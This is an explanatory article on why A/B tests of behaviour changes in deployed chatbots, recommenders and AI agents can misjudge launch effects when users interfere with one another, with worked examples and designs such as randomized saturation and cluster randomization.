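# Testing changes to a deployed AI's behaviour when users and content adapt

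## What an A/B test of an AI behaviour change measures

Companies that run chatbots, recommender systems and AI agents keep changing how those systems behave long after release. They might make a chatbot flatter people less, have an agent refuse more requests, or rank the posts in a feed by a new rule. A deliberate change to how a deployed AI acts towards its users is a behavioural intervention. The usual way to measure its effects is an A/B test. Software randomly assigns some users to the changed system (the treatment group) and leaves the others on the existing one (the control group), and analysts compare the outcomes of the two groups. The fraction of users who get the change is the treatment share.

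OpenAI A/B tests a candidate ChatGPT model after automated evaluations, hands-on trials by staff and safety checks, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which it wrote after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that flattered users. In the A/B test, a small number of users get the model, and the company looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

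A company runs an A/B test to predict what will happen once everyone has the change. But both groups in the test share an environment where most people usually still have the old version. If users affect one another, or if content creators respond to what the system rewards, the difference between the groups can poorly predict what happens after launch, even when the test is large and run correctly.

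### Potential outcomes and random assignment

Suppose a social platform changes its recommender so that abusive posts rank lower, and counts each user's harmful exposures over a week. Statisticians describe the effect of the change with potential outcomes, the results a person would have under each version. User $i$ has an outcome $Y_i(1)$ with the new ranking and $Y_i(0)$ with the old. If a user would have 7 exposures with the new ranking and 10 with the old, the effect on that user is −3. Hu, Li and Wager (2021), in *Average Direct and Indirect Causal Effects under Interference*, trace this way of analysing trials to Jerzy Neyman in 1923 and Donald Rubin in 1974.

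Nobody can observe both $Y_i(1)$ and $Y_i(0)$ for the same person in the same week. Random assignment solves this problem for averages but not for individuals. Because chance alone decides who gets the new ranking, heavy users, teenagers and people with unpleasant acquaintances appear in both groups in about the same proportions. The average among treated users is therefore a fair estimate of the average of $Y_i(1)$ over all users, and the control group's average is a fair estimate of the average of $Y_i(0)$. Subtracting the control average from the treatment average gives the difference in means, the main result of most A/B tests.

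### The no-interference assumption

Writing a user's outcome as $Y_i(1)$ already takes something for granted, namely that the user's week depends on the user's own version and on nobody else's. In words, no user's assignment affects any other user's outcome. To put it in symbols, let $z = (z_1, \dots, z_n)$ list the assignments of all $n$ users, with 1 for treatment and 0 for control, and let $Y_i(z)$ be what happens to user $i$ under that whole list. The assumption is then

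$$Y_i(z) = Y_i(z') \quad \text{whenever } z_i = z'_i.$$

User $i$'s outcome must depend only on which version user $i$ receives. If it also depends on which versions other users receive, the users interfere with one another.

Sävje, Aronow and Hudgens (2017), in *Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference*, credit the no-interference assumption to David Cox in 1958 and its now-standard form to Rubin, who in 1980 made it part of the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA). People often use "SUTVA" to mean only the no-interference part, but it also requires that "treatment" mean the same thing for everyone who gets it. Zheng and Zhao (2025) mention both conditions in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*. A new page layout easily meets the second condition, but a recommender that retrains on user data during the test may not, since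 its behaviour may change between day one and day twenty.

With no interference, each user has two potential outcomes. If interference of any kind is allowed, each user may have a different outcome under every possible list of assignments. There are eight such lists for three users and $2^n$ for $n$ users. *Average versus expected causal effects under interference* (Karwa, Airoldi and Rubin, 2026) describes a table with a row per user and $2^n$ columns, of which any actual experiment reveals exactly one column.

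### The effect of launching

Two of those columns matter for a launch decision: the one where everybody has the change and the one where nobody does. The global treatment effect is the difference between them, averaged over users:

$$\text{GTE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(Y_i(1,1,\dots,1) - Y_i(0,0,\dots,0)\big).$$

*Minimax-Optimal Static Estimators under Interference* (Delarue and Lobel, 2026) points out that no one can observe a system with a change applied to everyone and to no one at the same time, and that an ordinary A/B test observes neither state. The effect can also depend on when it is measured. *Experimental Design in Two-Sided Platforms* (Johari, Li and colleagues, 2020) studies marketplaces such as lodging sites and defines the effect of interest as the long-run effect, after bookings and availability have settled into their new pattern. The same choice makes sense for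 an AI system whose users need months to change their habits.

The difference in means is a good estimate of the global treatment effect when there is no interference, meaning that a user's outcome doesn't depend on which version other users have. A treated user's outcome in the test is then the same as it would be if everyone had the change, so the treated average estimates the average in the all-treated world. Likewise, the control average estimates the average in the all-control world, and the difference between the two estimates the global treatment effect. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) states that, for recommender systems under SUTVA, the difference in means converges on the global treatment effect as the number of users grows.

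Using an A/B test to estimate the effect of giving everyone a change requires assuming no interference, meaning that a user's outcome does not depend on which version other users get. Without this assumption, treated users' outcomes may differ from what they would be if everyone were treated, and control users' outcomes may differ from what they would be if no one were. Randomization does not solve this problem, because it makes the two groups similar in composition but leaves both exposed to the same mix of treated and untreated users.

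Adaptation can also invalidate the argument. If a producer changes what they post because many users have the new ranking, those users' assignments affect everyone else who sees the posts, which is another form of interference. A user who slowly comes to rely on a chatbot, or gets bored with it, may not affect anyone else, but a three-week test measures that user before their habits have finished changing, and the launch effect includes the later changes. Unless the errors happen to cancel, the measured effect equals the launch effect only when there is no interference and habits don't keep changing after the test.

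### A worked example

Suppose weekly harmful exposures per user follow the rule

$$Y = 10 - 3Z - 2s,$$

where $Z$ is 1 for a treated user and 0 for a control user, and $s$ is the treatment share. The new ranking spares its own user 3 exposures. It also helps everybody a little, because people who see less abuse pass less of it on, and this benefit grows with the share of users who have the change.

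Each user has 10 harmful exposures when nobody is treated and 5 when everybody is treated ($Z = s = 1$), so launching the change reduces harmful exposures by 5 per user.

In a test, treated users average $7 - 2s$ and control users average $10 - 2s$. The difference is −3 whatever $s$ is, because the benefit that spreads reaches both groups equally and cancels when the analyst subtracts. The test therefore leaves out two fifths of the effect of launching, and making the test bigger does not reduce that share.

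If the sign of the last term changes, so that $Y = 10 - 3Z + 2s$, the ranking moves some of the harm onto other people. For example, harassers who can no longer reach their usual targets might look for new ones. The test still shows a reduction of 3, but each user has 9 exposures when everybody is treated, so launch cuts harm by only 1.

The analyst cannot tell the two situations apart from the test's data alone. At a treatment share of one half, the group averages are 6 and 9 if the benefit spreads, and 8 and 11 if the harm moves, but the analyst does not know that the all-control level is 10. The test supplies two averages, and there are three unknowns (the starting level, the effect on the treated user and the effect of the share). Last month's figures might supply the starting level if harmful exposures were otherwise steady, but exposures also rise and fall with the news, the season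 and the company's other launches.

Zheng and Zhao recommend comparing estimates at different stages of a rollout. A change in the estimate as the share of treated users rises can reveal interference, but a constant estimate does not rule it out. In this example, the estimate is 3 at every share, but it is wrong about the effect of launch by 2. Karwa and colleagues give the general reason. They split any outcome into a part that depends on the user's own treatment, a part that depends on the treatment of others, and an interaction between the two. If the interaction is zero, the effect of a user's own treatment is the same whatever treatment others have, so the difference in means stays constant however strong the spillovers are.

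If the ranking works better for its users when more people have it, the model needs an interaction term, as in $Y = 10 - 3Z - 2s - Zs$. The measured cut then grows with the treated share, from 3.01 at 1% to 3.5 at 50%, and extending that line to 100% gives 4. The true effect of launch is a cut of 6. The test misses the other 2 because the $-2s$ term lowers $Y$ equally for treated and control users.

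Delarue and Lobel construct a case in which the test gets even the direction of the effect wrong. Five users are all connected, and each one's outcome, where higher is better, starts at 1 and falls by one half for every *other* user who has the change. Launching to all five takes everyone from 1 to −1. But in any mixed test, a treated user is affected by one fewer treated user than a control user is, so treated users always score one half higher. The example was designed to make estimation as hard as possible, and in a population of millions where everyone affects everyone, one fewer treated user would hardly matter. The problem is more realistic for households and small teams. Delarue and Lobel also prove a less contrived result about estimators that weight each outcome only by whether that user was treated. In an evenly split test, no such estimator has a smaller worst-case error than always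 answering "zero" once the combined influence of a user's neighbours can be as large as the largest possible effect of the user's own treatment.

### How little of the launched world a test contains

*Journey to the Centre of Cluster* (2026) describes estimating the global effect on a network as a problem of extrapolation, since treated users often have many neighbours in the control group. For example, suppose each user has 10 contacts whose versions affect the user's experience, and a fair coin assigns each person to treatment or control. A user experiences what a full launch would be like only if the user and all 10 contacts are in treatment, which has a probability of (1/2)^11, or 1 in 2,048. With 20 contacts, it is about 1 in 2 million. At the small treatment shares that companies prefer for untried behaviour, the chance is effectively zero.

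Karwa and colleagues show formally that if the experimenter assigns users independently and assumes nothing about the shape of the spillovers, the number of users needed to estimate the full launch effect can grow exponentially with the number of contacts. The experimenter can avoid this by taking the network into account when assigning users, or by assuming a formula for the spillovers, such as the linear rule in the example, though the estimate is then only as good as the formula.

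### Two adaptation gaps

Zheng and Zhao, who work at the gaming platform Roblox, have a way of writing the error that does not depend on a network at all. They compare three worlds: one where everybody has had the old version long enough for behaviour to settle, one where everybody has had the new version equally long, and the mixed world of the test. The launch effect is the new version's average outcome in its own settled world minus the old version's average in its own. The test gives the new version's average in the mixed world minus the old version's average in that same mixed world. Subtract the launch effect from the test result, regroup the terms by version, and the error is

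$$(\text{new}_{\text{mixed}} - \text{new}_{\text{own}}) - (\text{old}_{\text{mixed}} - \text{old}_{\text{own}}).$$

Each bracket is an adaptation gap, the difference between how a version performs during the test and how it performs after the whole platform has adjusted to it.

In the worked example, when the benefit spreads and the treatment share is 1%, treated users average 6.98 harmful exposures during the test but would average 5 after launch, a gap of 1.98. Control users average 9.98 during the test but would average 10 in a world without the change, a gap of −0.02. Subtracting the second gap from the first gives an error of 2, which is the difference between the measured effect of −3 and the true effect of −5. Nearly all of the error comes from the new version's average, because a small test barely changes the conditions that existed under the old version. At a 50% share the gaps are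 1 and −1, so the error is still 2 but is split equally between the two versions.

Zheng and Zhao expect the error to usually favour the old version, because a new ranking in a small test cannot make a niche post popular, generate much training data of its own, or give producers a reason to change what they make. In one of their cases, creators updated their thumbnails only after a redesign had launched. They also report that changes to a recommender's ranking objective showed small gains before launch and consistently larger ones afterwards. This fits their expectation, but they don't give the size of the gains or explain how they made the later comparisons, so other changes on the platform could account for some of the difference.

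It seems too strong as a rule about direction. It holds for changes whose benefits build on themselves. When harm moves elsewhere, the gaps have the opposite signs and the test makes the new version look better than it is. The same happens when users compete for something scarce. For example, suppose an AI agent books restaurant tables a few seconds faster than its predecessor. In a test, its users get more tables, largely by taking ones the control group would have booked. Once everyone has the faster agent, the total number of tables is the same as before.

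Research on marketplaces, where this kind of competition is common, suggests how large the error can be. Johari and colleagues cite an auction experiment by Blake and Coey in which interference threw the estimate off by a factor of two, simulations by Fradkin in which a test of search and recommendation changes overstated the true effect by 50%, and an experiment by Holtz and colleagues in which the estimated bias was almost a third of the treatment effect. None of these figures comes from an AI assistant, and it would be a mistake to apply them to one, because private conversations with a chatbot probably give users fewer ways to affect each other than a lodging site does.

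### Which question each number answers

In the worked example, the difference in means exactly measures the effect of treating one user on that user's own outcome, not the full launch effect of −3. The rest of the launch effect is what Hu and colleagues call the average indirect effect, which is the sum of the effects of treating one user on everyone else's outcomes. Treating one more person out of $n$ raises the treated share by $1/n$. That changes each other user's exposures by $2/n$, or about 2 in total across the population.

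| Quantity | Question it answers | Benefit spreads (−2s) | Harm moves to others (+2s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | With both versions running side by side, how does having the new one change a user's own exposures? | −3 | −3 |
| Average indirect effect | How much does treating one user change everyone else's exposures in total? | −2 | +2 |
| Global treatment effect | How do exposures per user change if everyone gets the new version instead of no one? | −5 | −1 |

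The rows add up because the rule is linear. More generally, Hu and colleagues prove that when a test assigns each user independently, the direct and indirect effects sum to the effect of raising everyone's chance of treatment by a tiny amount. If abuse collapses only after most of a community stops passing it on, that sum, measured with 1% of users treated, will be a very poor guide to the effect of launching.

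Some decisions call for the figure in the top row. A parent choosing whether to switch on an optional filter for one child needs −3, and that figure is also close to what a company needs when it adds a setting that few people will use. Sävje and colleagues show that in a large experiment the standard estimators come close to the typical effect of a person's own treatment, even when nobody knows how the participants affect each other, as long as they do so only to a limited extent. But they warn that the usual confidence intervals may be too narrow.

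A narrow interval around −3 does more harm than good if it persuades people that the effect of a full launch is settled. Shekhar and Howard (2026), in *Choosing Online Experiment Designs under Interference in Ads, Recommendations, and Member-Experience Systems*, define design bias as the difference between the effect a design estimates on average and the effect of a full launch, and they count it separately from statistical noise. Adding users reduces the noise but not the bias. To reduce the bias, the experimenter has to change which users get the new version together, or for how long, and which change is worth making depends on how those users affect each other.

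## Finding how treated and control users affect each other

A company must choose a design before it has any results, so it has to work out from the product how one user's version could change another user's outcome. Shekhar and Howard start by auditing four things: the unit the change acts on, the unit whose outcome the company measures, the resources both groups draw on, and the time over which effects carry over. In the worked example, the change acts on a viewer's feed, the outcome is that viewer's weekly harmful exposures, and both groups draw on the same posts. Abuse can pass from one user to another within hours, but a harasser who has lost an audience may need weeks to find a new one.

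Whether treated and control users affect each other's results depends as much on the outcome measured as on the change tested. Suppose a company makes its chatbot less flattering. If it measures how users rate their own chats, one user's version seems unlikely to affect another user's ratings. But if it measures how often users quarrel with their partners, one partner's version affects the results for both.

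In AI systems, treated and control users can affect each other through direct contact, competition for something scarce, a shared pool of content, or a shared model that learns from both groups. Jia, Frazier and colleagues (2025), in *Experimentation Under Non-stationary Interference*, point out that the links between users change as people join, leave and get different recommendations, so an old friend list doesn't reliably show who affects whom. Trencséni (2026), in *Network Effects in Randomized Experiments*, suggests using logs of who sees whose content. In Trencséni's simulations, an estimate that relied on the friendship network was far off when a fifth of the recorded friendships carried no influence and an equal number of real links were missing from the record.

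### Direct contact

People post more when their friends post more. Suppose a change leads a user to write one extra post, the user's friends respond by writing half a post more between them, their friends respond with a quarter of a post more, and so on. The total is $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots = 2$ extra posts, so launching the change has twice its effect on one user alone. An A/B test measures only the first post, because the friends' responses cancel, like the $-2s$ term in the worked example.

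Trencséni simulated this process on networks of up to a billion users. When users had similar numbers of friends, the test measured about half of the launch effect at this strength of response, and a tenth when each extra post prompted 0.9 more. Running the test longer did not help. With the same response per friend, the test missed even more of the effect on networks where a few users had very many friends. A simulation can't determine how strongly real users respond.

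With a sharing feature, a shared post can bring back someone who had stopped using the platform, and that person may then share posts with others. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Causal Estimation of Share-Induced Engagement with Flywheel Effects* that a standard test can badly mismeasure such a feature's effect or fail to detect it. When users affect each other directly, then, the test usually understates the launch effect, but it overstates the benefit when harm moves to other people.

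Most chatbot users never interact inside the product, but some work in shared projects. Members of a shared ChatGPT project see the same chats, files and instructions, and the project has its own memory of details that members share, according to OpenAI's *More ways to work with your team*. Every plan from Free to Enterprise includes project sharing, and ChatGPT can draw on anything in the project when it answers, according to OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT*. If the new version gives a treated member a more careful analysis and it stays in the project, ChatGPT may use it when answering a colleague in the control group. The control group's answers would then improve, and the test would understate the new version's benefit.

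Everyone in a group chat sees the same reply, so a company cannot give treated and control users in that chat different versions of the AI. ChatGPT used to offer group chats, and OpenAI's *Group chats in ChatGPT* explains that they were separate from users' private conversations. This separation confined the most direct influence to the people in the chat. According to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, nobody has been able to create or join one since July 9, 2026.

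A test that gives an assistant to only some coworkers may miss effects that depend on several of them having it. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms, half of whom got Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into email, document and meeting software. Workers who used it in more than half of the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, but their time in meetings did not change. Workers can get through email faster on their own, but shortening a meeting takes several people, and the median worker had only one close coworker with access. At firms where more people used Copilot, a larger share of its users turned to it in meetings, so it may be more useful there when colleagues have it too. However, Dillon and colleagues found few differences in the effects for workers who had more close coworkers with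 access. This is weak evidence about a full rollout, because no firm could buy more than 300 licences.

### Competition for something scarce

Suppose a feed boosts the posts of half its creators, chosen at random. Viewers have 100 hours to spend and used to split them evenly between the two halves. If the boosted creators now get 60 hours and the others 40, the test shows a 50% advantage. But if the feed boosted every creator, they would still have only 100 hours to share, so the average creator would gain nothing.

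Competition usually makes the test overstate the launch effect, whether a gain or a loss. If a new agent makes fewer restaurant bookings, it leaves more tables for the control group, so the drop looks larger than it would be after launch. The size of the overstatement depends on whether tables or diners are in short supply. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) cites earlier work reporting interference bias of up to 230% of the effect size in advertising tests where both groups spend from one budget.

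AI agents that trade in one market compete in the same way. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees in four parallel copies of an office market. In two copies, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In these mixed markets, participants with Opus completed about two more deals each than those with Haiku. Anthropic estimated that an Opus agent sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less.

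Upgrading everyone from Haiku to Opus can't give everyone the savings seen in the mixed markets, because each dollar a buyer saves is a dollar a seller loses. When both sides upgrade, the estimated effects of their upgrades on the price nearly cancel, leaving it about 23 cents higher. Extra deals would be a real gain, but there is no sign that everyone could have them. The all-Opus market where goods really changed hands had 186 deals, while the other three markets, two of them mixed, averaged 199. These are small numbers from volunteers in one office, and Anthropic ran no all-Haiku market, which it would need to measure the full effect of the upgrade.

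### Shared content and shared models

Users who never interact may still read the same creators. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (Su and Yan, 2026) describes this problem in LinkedIn's feed, where creators respond to the combined feedback of treated and control viewers. As Zheng and Zhao warned, a small test gives creators little reason to change what they make, and any changes they do make reach both groups. The test therefore understates the benefit of launching a new ranking if it would lead creators to write more helpful posts, and overstates the benefit if they would learn to game it instead.

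Chatbot output enters a pool of this kind when people publish it. If a new version makes fewer mistakes in code, its users publish better code. Control users who copy that code also benefit, so the test again understates the gain.

A shared model can let users affect each other even when they have no friends, posts or market in common. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* uses the term "symbiosis bias" for the error that results when both versions of a recommender learn from pooled data. If the new version collects data that shows what newcomers like, the old version learns from it too, and the test understates the improvement. A chatbot has the same problem if its developer retrains both versions on ratings from all users during the test. The test can also overstate the improvement if data from the new version makes the old one worse.

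### Where interference is weak

None of these routes matters much when people talk to a chatbot in private and keep the answers to themselves, and the developer doesn't update the model during the test. One user's question about a rash has no bearing on another user's question about tax. This is a fairly safe judgment based on how the product works, rather than a measurement. Shekhar and Howard recommend randomizing individual users for changes like this, and more complicated designs would lose precision for little benefit.

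Interference becomes strong when a chatbot works in a shared workspace or a group chat, when people publish what it writes, or when it acts as an agent in a market with other users' agents. A company can't assign the chatbot a single level of interference, because the same model may be used in all of these settings.

### Varying the treatment share

The direct check for interference is to randomize the treatment share itself. The company divides its users into regions, or other groups that have little to do with one another, and randomly gives some regions a treatment share of 10% and others 50%. It then randomly assigns individual users within each region. Statisticians call this a randomized saturation design. In the worked example, where $Y = 10 - 3Z - 2s$, it would produce these averages:

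| Weekly harmful exposures per user | Regions at 10% | Regions at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Treated users | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Control users | 9.8 | 9.0 |
| Reduction (control minus treated) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| All users | 9.5 | 7.5 |

The control averages suggest that users affect each other, but the reduction doesn't, because it is again 3 at every share. Control users never get the new ranking, yet they average 9.8 harmful exposures where a tenth of users have it and 9.0 where half do. If the ranking moved harm onto other people, the control average would rise from 10.2 to 11.0.

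The last row gives the launch effect. Raising the share by 40 percentage points lowers the overall average by 2, so raising the share by 100 points would lower the average by 5, the true effect. Trencséni shows that this calculation works when the average outcome changes linearly with the share. Two shares aren't enough to check this, so testing a third is useful.

The straight line does not fit features such as multiplayer games, which people adopt once enough of their friends have. In Trencséni's simulations, adoption of such features stalled when the share of treated users was below a critical level, and spread through the whole network, including control users, when it was above that level. In this case, the difference between the groups shrinks as the treated share rises, which is a sign that the groups are affecting each other.

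The test also needs to run in the regions at the same time. In Trencséni's simulations, when the two shares ran one after the other, even a small drift in how much people post made the estimate very inaccurate.

Control averages will differ a little between regions by chance. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (Liu, Shaikh and Zhong, 2026) shows how to tell such a difference from a real spillover. If other people's versions make no difference, a control user would have had the same outcome at either share. The analyst can therefore shuffle the "10%" and "50%" labels among the regions, recalculate the gap between the control averages each time, and count how often it is at least as large as the observed gap. The shuffle must move labels between whole regions, because redrawing individual assignments would turn some control users into treated users, and the analyst doesn't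 know what their outcomes would have been.

The number of regions therefore matters a lot. Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with two groups at 60% and two at 20%. There are only six ways to assign those shares, so even the most extreme result has a 1 in 6 chance of arising by luck, however many users each group contains. With three regions at each share the chance is 1 in 20, and with five it is 1 in 252. When Liu and colleagues applied their tests to a cash-transfer experiment in Malawi with few areas at each share, they rejected none of the hypotheses they examined, which is poor evidence that spillovers were absent.

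The method assumes that users in one region don't influence users in another, but online friendships cross regions. If some of the benefit spreads from the 50% regions to the 10% regions, the control averages move closer together and the method underestimates the spillover.

### Blocking a route

Experimenters can sometimes block one of the ways users affect each other instead of measuring it. Donati and Song (2026) did this in a Facebook experiment that reached about a million people, reported in *The Influence of the Vocal Few*. They showed users posts for a racial justice organization with no visible comments, two supportive comments, two opposing comments, or one of each. Users could add their own comments, and a new supportive comment under a post with two opposing ones would have changed the treatment for everyone who saw the post later. To prevent this, software immediately hid each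 new comment from everyone except its author and the page's owner.

Opposing comments raised link clicks by 15% compared with no comments. They also raised reactions, comments and shares by about 43%, though only about 0.02% of the people reached did any of these things. The blocking was incomplete because reactions and shares stayed visible, but few new ones arrived compared with the 71 reactions and 12 shares the average post already had.

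Blocking makes the test less realistic. Early comments normally draw replies, and the mix of opinion shifts over the life of a post. Donati and Song acknowledge that they measured how a fixed comment section affects its readers, without the discussion it would have generated. In the worked example, blocking would remove the $-2s$ term during the test, so the company would get a trustworthy −3 but learn nothing about the other −2. It could also stop treated and control members of a shared ChatGPT project from seeing each other's chats, but the test would then leave out the sharing that people use projects for.

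### Matching the design to the route

Several designs still let users affect each other and make the test more like a full launch. Cluster randomization assigns each group of connected users to a single version. A switchback moves a whole market or region back and forth between versions. Two-sided randomization assigns versions on both sides of a platform, such as viewers and creators. A budget split gives the treated and control groups separate advertising budgets.

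A company often doesn't know which route will matter most. Shekhar and Howard score every design under each plausible combination of routes and choose the one with the best worst-case score. Using this method, they chose user randomization for a sample of Criteo advertising data, switchbacks for a sample of Open Bandit recommendation data, and cluster randomization for a sample from KuaiRand, another recommendation dataset. They simulated the spillovers, so the results don't show how strong interference is on those platforms, but they are a good reason not to use one design for everything. The table adapts their catalogue of designs to the routes above.

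| Route | Likely error in an ordinary A/B test | Design to consider | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or none (private chat, frozen model) | Little from interference | Randomize individual users | An overlooked route biases the result |
| Direct contact | Understates benefits that spread; overstates the benefit if harm moves | Cluster randomization, or varied treatment shares to measure the spillover itself | Fewer units to compare, and influence leaks between groups |
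| Competition in a market | Overstates | Switchback or two-sided randomization | Carryover between periods, or a complex design and analysis |
| Competition for an advertising budget | Usually overstates | Budget split | Hard to build, and may change what the test measures |
| Shared pool of content | Understates if producers' responses help; overstates if they game the change | Two-sided randomization, or clusters of producers with their audiences | Producers and audiences overlap |
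| Shared model | Usually understates improvements | Separate training data for each version | Each version has less data to learn from |

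## Assigning whole groups together

If abuse spreads mainly between friends, cluster randomization gives treated users mostly treated friends and control users mostly untreated ones, so each group's conditions are closer to what they would be if everyone, or no one, had the change. *Graph Cluster Randomization* (Ugander, Karrer and colleagues, 2013) adapts the method to social networks, where groups have no obvious boundaries and software has to define them.

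### From a graph to an estimate

The company starts by building a graph, a map in which each user is a point and a line joins any two users who can affect each other. The lines can be weighted, for example by how often one user saw the other's posts last month. Software then divides the graph into clusters in a way meant to leave few heavy lines between them. For their simulations in *Design and analysis of experiments in networks*, Eckles, Karrer and Ugander (2014) picked a user, set aside everyone within a fixed number of steps, and repeated this with the remaining users until none were left. The picked users became the centres of clusters, and everyone else joined the nearest centre.

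Next, the software assigns each cluster to treatment or control by a coin toss, so every member of a cluster gets the same version. The analyst adds up the outcomes within each cluster. Because clusters differ in size, the analyst finds the average per user by dividing the average cluster total by the average cluster size, and then compares the treated clusters with the control clusters. The margin of error also has to be calculated from the differences between clusters, because counting every user as a separate observation makes the interval too narrow.

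Assigning people in clusters makes it much more likely that a test includes users in the conditions they would face after launch. If a coin flip assigns each person separately, the chance that a user and 10 contacts are all treated is 1 in 2,048. If those 11 people fall into only two clusters, and a coin flip assigns each cluster, the chance rises to 1 in 4.

Ugander and colleagues call a user "network exposed" to the treatment when the user responds just as they would if everyone had it. The experimenter has to decide which users count as exposed, for example those whose contacts are all treated. If that choice is right, weighting the exposed users by how likely they were to be exposed gives an unbiased estimate. Ugander and colleagues proved that with well-chosen clusters the variance of this estimate grows only in proportion to the number of contacts, whereas it can grow exponentially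 when each user is assigned independently. The proof assumes that each extra step outward from a user multiplies the number of people reached by no more than a fixed factor.

Eckles and colleagues doubted that anyone could correctly choose which users to count as experiencing a full launch. If friends influence each other, friends of friends also affect a user one step later, so a user whose contacts all have the new version still isn't in the same situation as after a full launch. In their simulations, assigning clusters together reduced the bias a great deal but didn't remove it, and it helped most in networks with tight local groups and strong influence between people. Analysing only users surrounded by their own version reduced the bias further, but it often reduced precision so much that the plain difference in means had the smaller overall error.

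### The gain and the cost in numbers

In the worked example, $Y = 10 - 3Z - 2s$, the spillover depended on $s$, the treated share of all users. Assigning whole clusters can't help with that, because everyone affects everyone equally. Suppose instead that $s$ is the treated share of a user's contacts, that 70% of those contacts are in the user's own cluster, and that half of all clusters are treated.

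For a treated user, the 70% inside the cluster are treated, and so are half of the 30% outside, which makes $s = 0.85$. For a control user, $s = 0.15$.

| Weekly harmful exposures per user | Individual randomization, half treated | Clusters holding 70% of contacts | Everyone or no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated users | 6.0 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Control users | 9.0 | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| Reduction | 3.0 | 4.4 | 5.0 |

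Assigning whole clusters recovers 1.4 of the 2 exposures that the ordinary test misses. If the ranking instead moved harm onto contacts, the true reduction would be 1. The cluster estimate would be 1.6, again much closer than the ordinary test's estimate of 3.

The cost comes from the fact that people in a cluster resemble each other. Students at one university all see the same ugly argument in the same week, so the second student adds less information than a stranger would. The intra-cluster correlation, $\rho$, measures this resemblance. It is 0 when members of a cluster are no more alike than strangers and 1 when they are identical. With $m$ users in each cluster, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor known as the design effect:

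$$\text{Design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With 200 users per cluster and a correlation of 0.01, the design effect is $1 + 199 \times 0.01 = 2.99$. A million users then provide as much information as about 334,000 independent users. Even this small correlation reduces the effective sample size by about two thirds and makes the margin of error 1.73 times as wide.

This trade is good only if the spillover is strong enough. Suppose individual users' weekly exposures have a standard deviation of 10. With a million users, half of them treated, the standard error is 0.02 with individual randomization and 0.035 with clusters. Both are tiny compared with the drop in bias from 2 to 0.6. But if the spillover term were 0.02 instead of 2, using clusters would be more work and give a less accurate estimate. The typical total error, including both bias and noise, would be about 0.035 with clusters and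 about 0.028 with individual randomization.

### Friends, places, products and workplaces

Friendship is a poor basis for small, closed clusters. Social networks are so densely connected that dividing one into many such clusters separates a large number of friends. *Randomized Graph Cluster Randomization* (2020) reports that in a Caltech network of 762 people, the average member had 44 friends, but friends and friends of friends together made up 64% of the network. At the other universities listed, that share ranged from 21% to 66%.

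When competition is local, groups can be defined by geography. If an AI agent competes with other agents for restaurant tables, the company can give everyone in a city the same agent, since few diners in Leeds want a table in Bristol. In online shops, the groups should contain products that buyers see as substitutes. Amazon randomizes products rather than customers in its price tests because it doesn't charge customers different prices for the same product. *Science of price experimentation at Amazon* (Cooprider and Nassiri, 2023) describes ways of assigning products that are meant to prevent spillovers.

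For an AI assistant, the natural cluster is often a workplace. Everyone at a firm would get the same version, so one employee's work with the new version on a shared project could not improve the answers a colleague gets from the old one. Researchers could also see effects that need several people, such as shorter meetings. It is fairly clear who belongs to a firm, although employees who use a personal account at home may get the other version there.

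When whole firms are randomized, precision depends heavily on the number of firms. Dillon and colleagues' Copilot trial randomized individuals, about 108 at each firm. If it had randomized firms instead, a correlation of 0.05 between coworkers' outcomes would have made its 7,137 workers about as informative as 1,100 independent ones, or fewer if the firms varied much in size. Coworkers share deadlines, managers and software, so a correlation of 0.05 seems plausible.

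A similar choice of scale arises in schools, where pupils in a class share answers, which is a reason to give the whole class the same version of an AI tutor. But a teacher who takes several classes may change the lessons in all of them after seeing what the new version does in one, and then the whole school needs the same version. Assigning by school prevents this spillover between classes but leaves far fewer units to compare.

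### Running both designs side by side

A company can test whether assigning users by cluster changes the result by randomizing some users individually and others in clusters during the same weeks. Without interference, the two designs should give the same estimate, apart from chance. In the worked example, the estimates are 3 and 4.4, and they differ because of spillover.

Saveski and colleagues made this comparison on LinkedIn in 2017. Facebook's system makes it by default in cluster tests, according to *Network experimentation at scale* (Karrer, Shi and colleagues, 2020). Karrer, Shi and colleagues found substantial interference in several product changes, but they also warn that clustering can reduce bias too little to matter beside the noise it adds. The comparison lets a team learn afterwards whether clustering was worthwhile.

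The fullest public account comes from the lodging site Airbnb. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2025) describes a March 2019 test of a change in the fees that guests pay. The test raised fees for treated listings and lowered them for control listings. To build clusters, software placed each listing in a 16-dimensional space so that listings viewed in the same search session lay close together. It then repeatedly split that space to form clusters of up to 1,000 listings.

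Holtz and colleagues then randomized twice. They first randomly assigned a quarter of the clusters to individual randomization and the rest to cluster randomization. They then randomized treatment by listing in the first group and by cluster in the second. Each cluster had to stay within one design because a listing provides a proper test of individual randomization only if its close competitors are also randomized individually.

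| Airbnb fee experiment | Individual randomization | Cluster randomization |
|---|---|---|
| Listings | 647,377 | 1,955,405, in 5,960 clusters |
| Effect of higher fees on bookings per listing | −0.345 | −0.277 |
| Standard error | 0.013 | 0.012 |

Airbnb multiplied the booking figures by an undisclosed constant, so only their relative sizes are meaningful. The gap of 0.068 is 19.76% of the individually randomized estimate, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. The likely cause is competition. Guests who see a mixture of high and low fees move to the cheaper listings, which they couldn't do if every listing had the higher fee. Hosts copying each other is a less likely explanation, since only 21.3% had looked at another listing in their area during the previous month.

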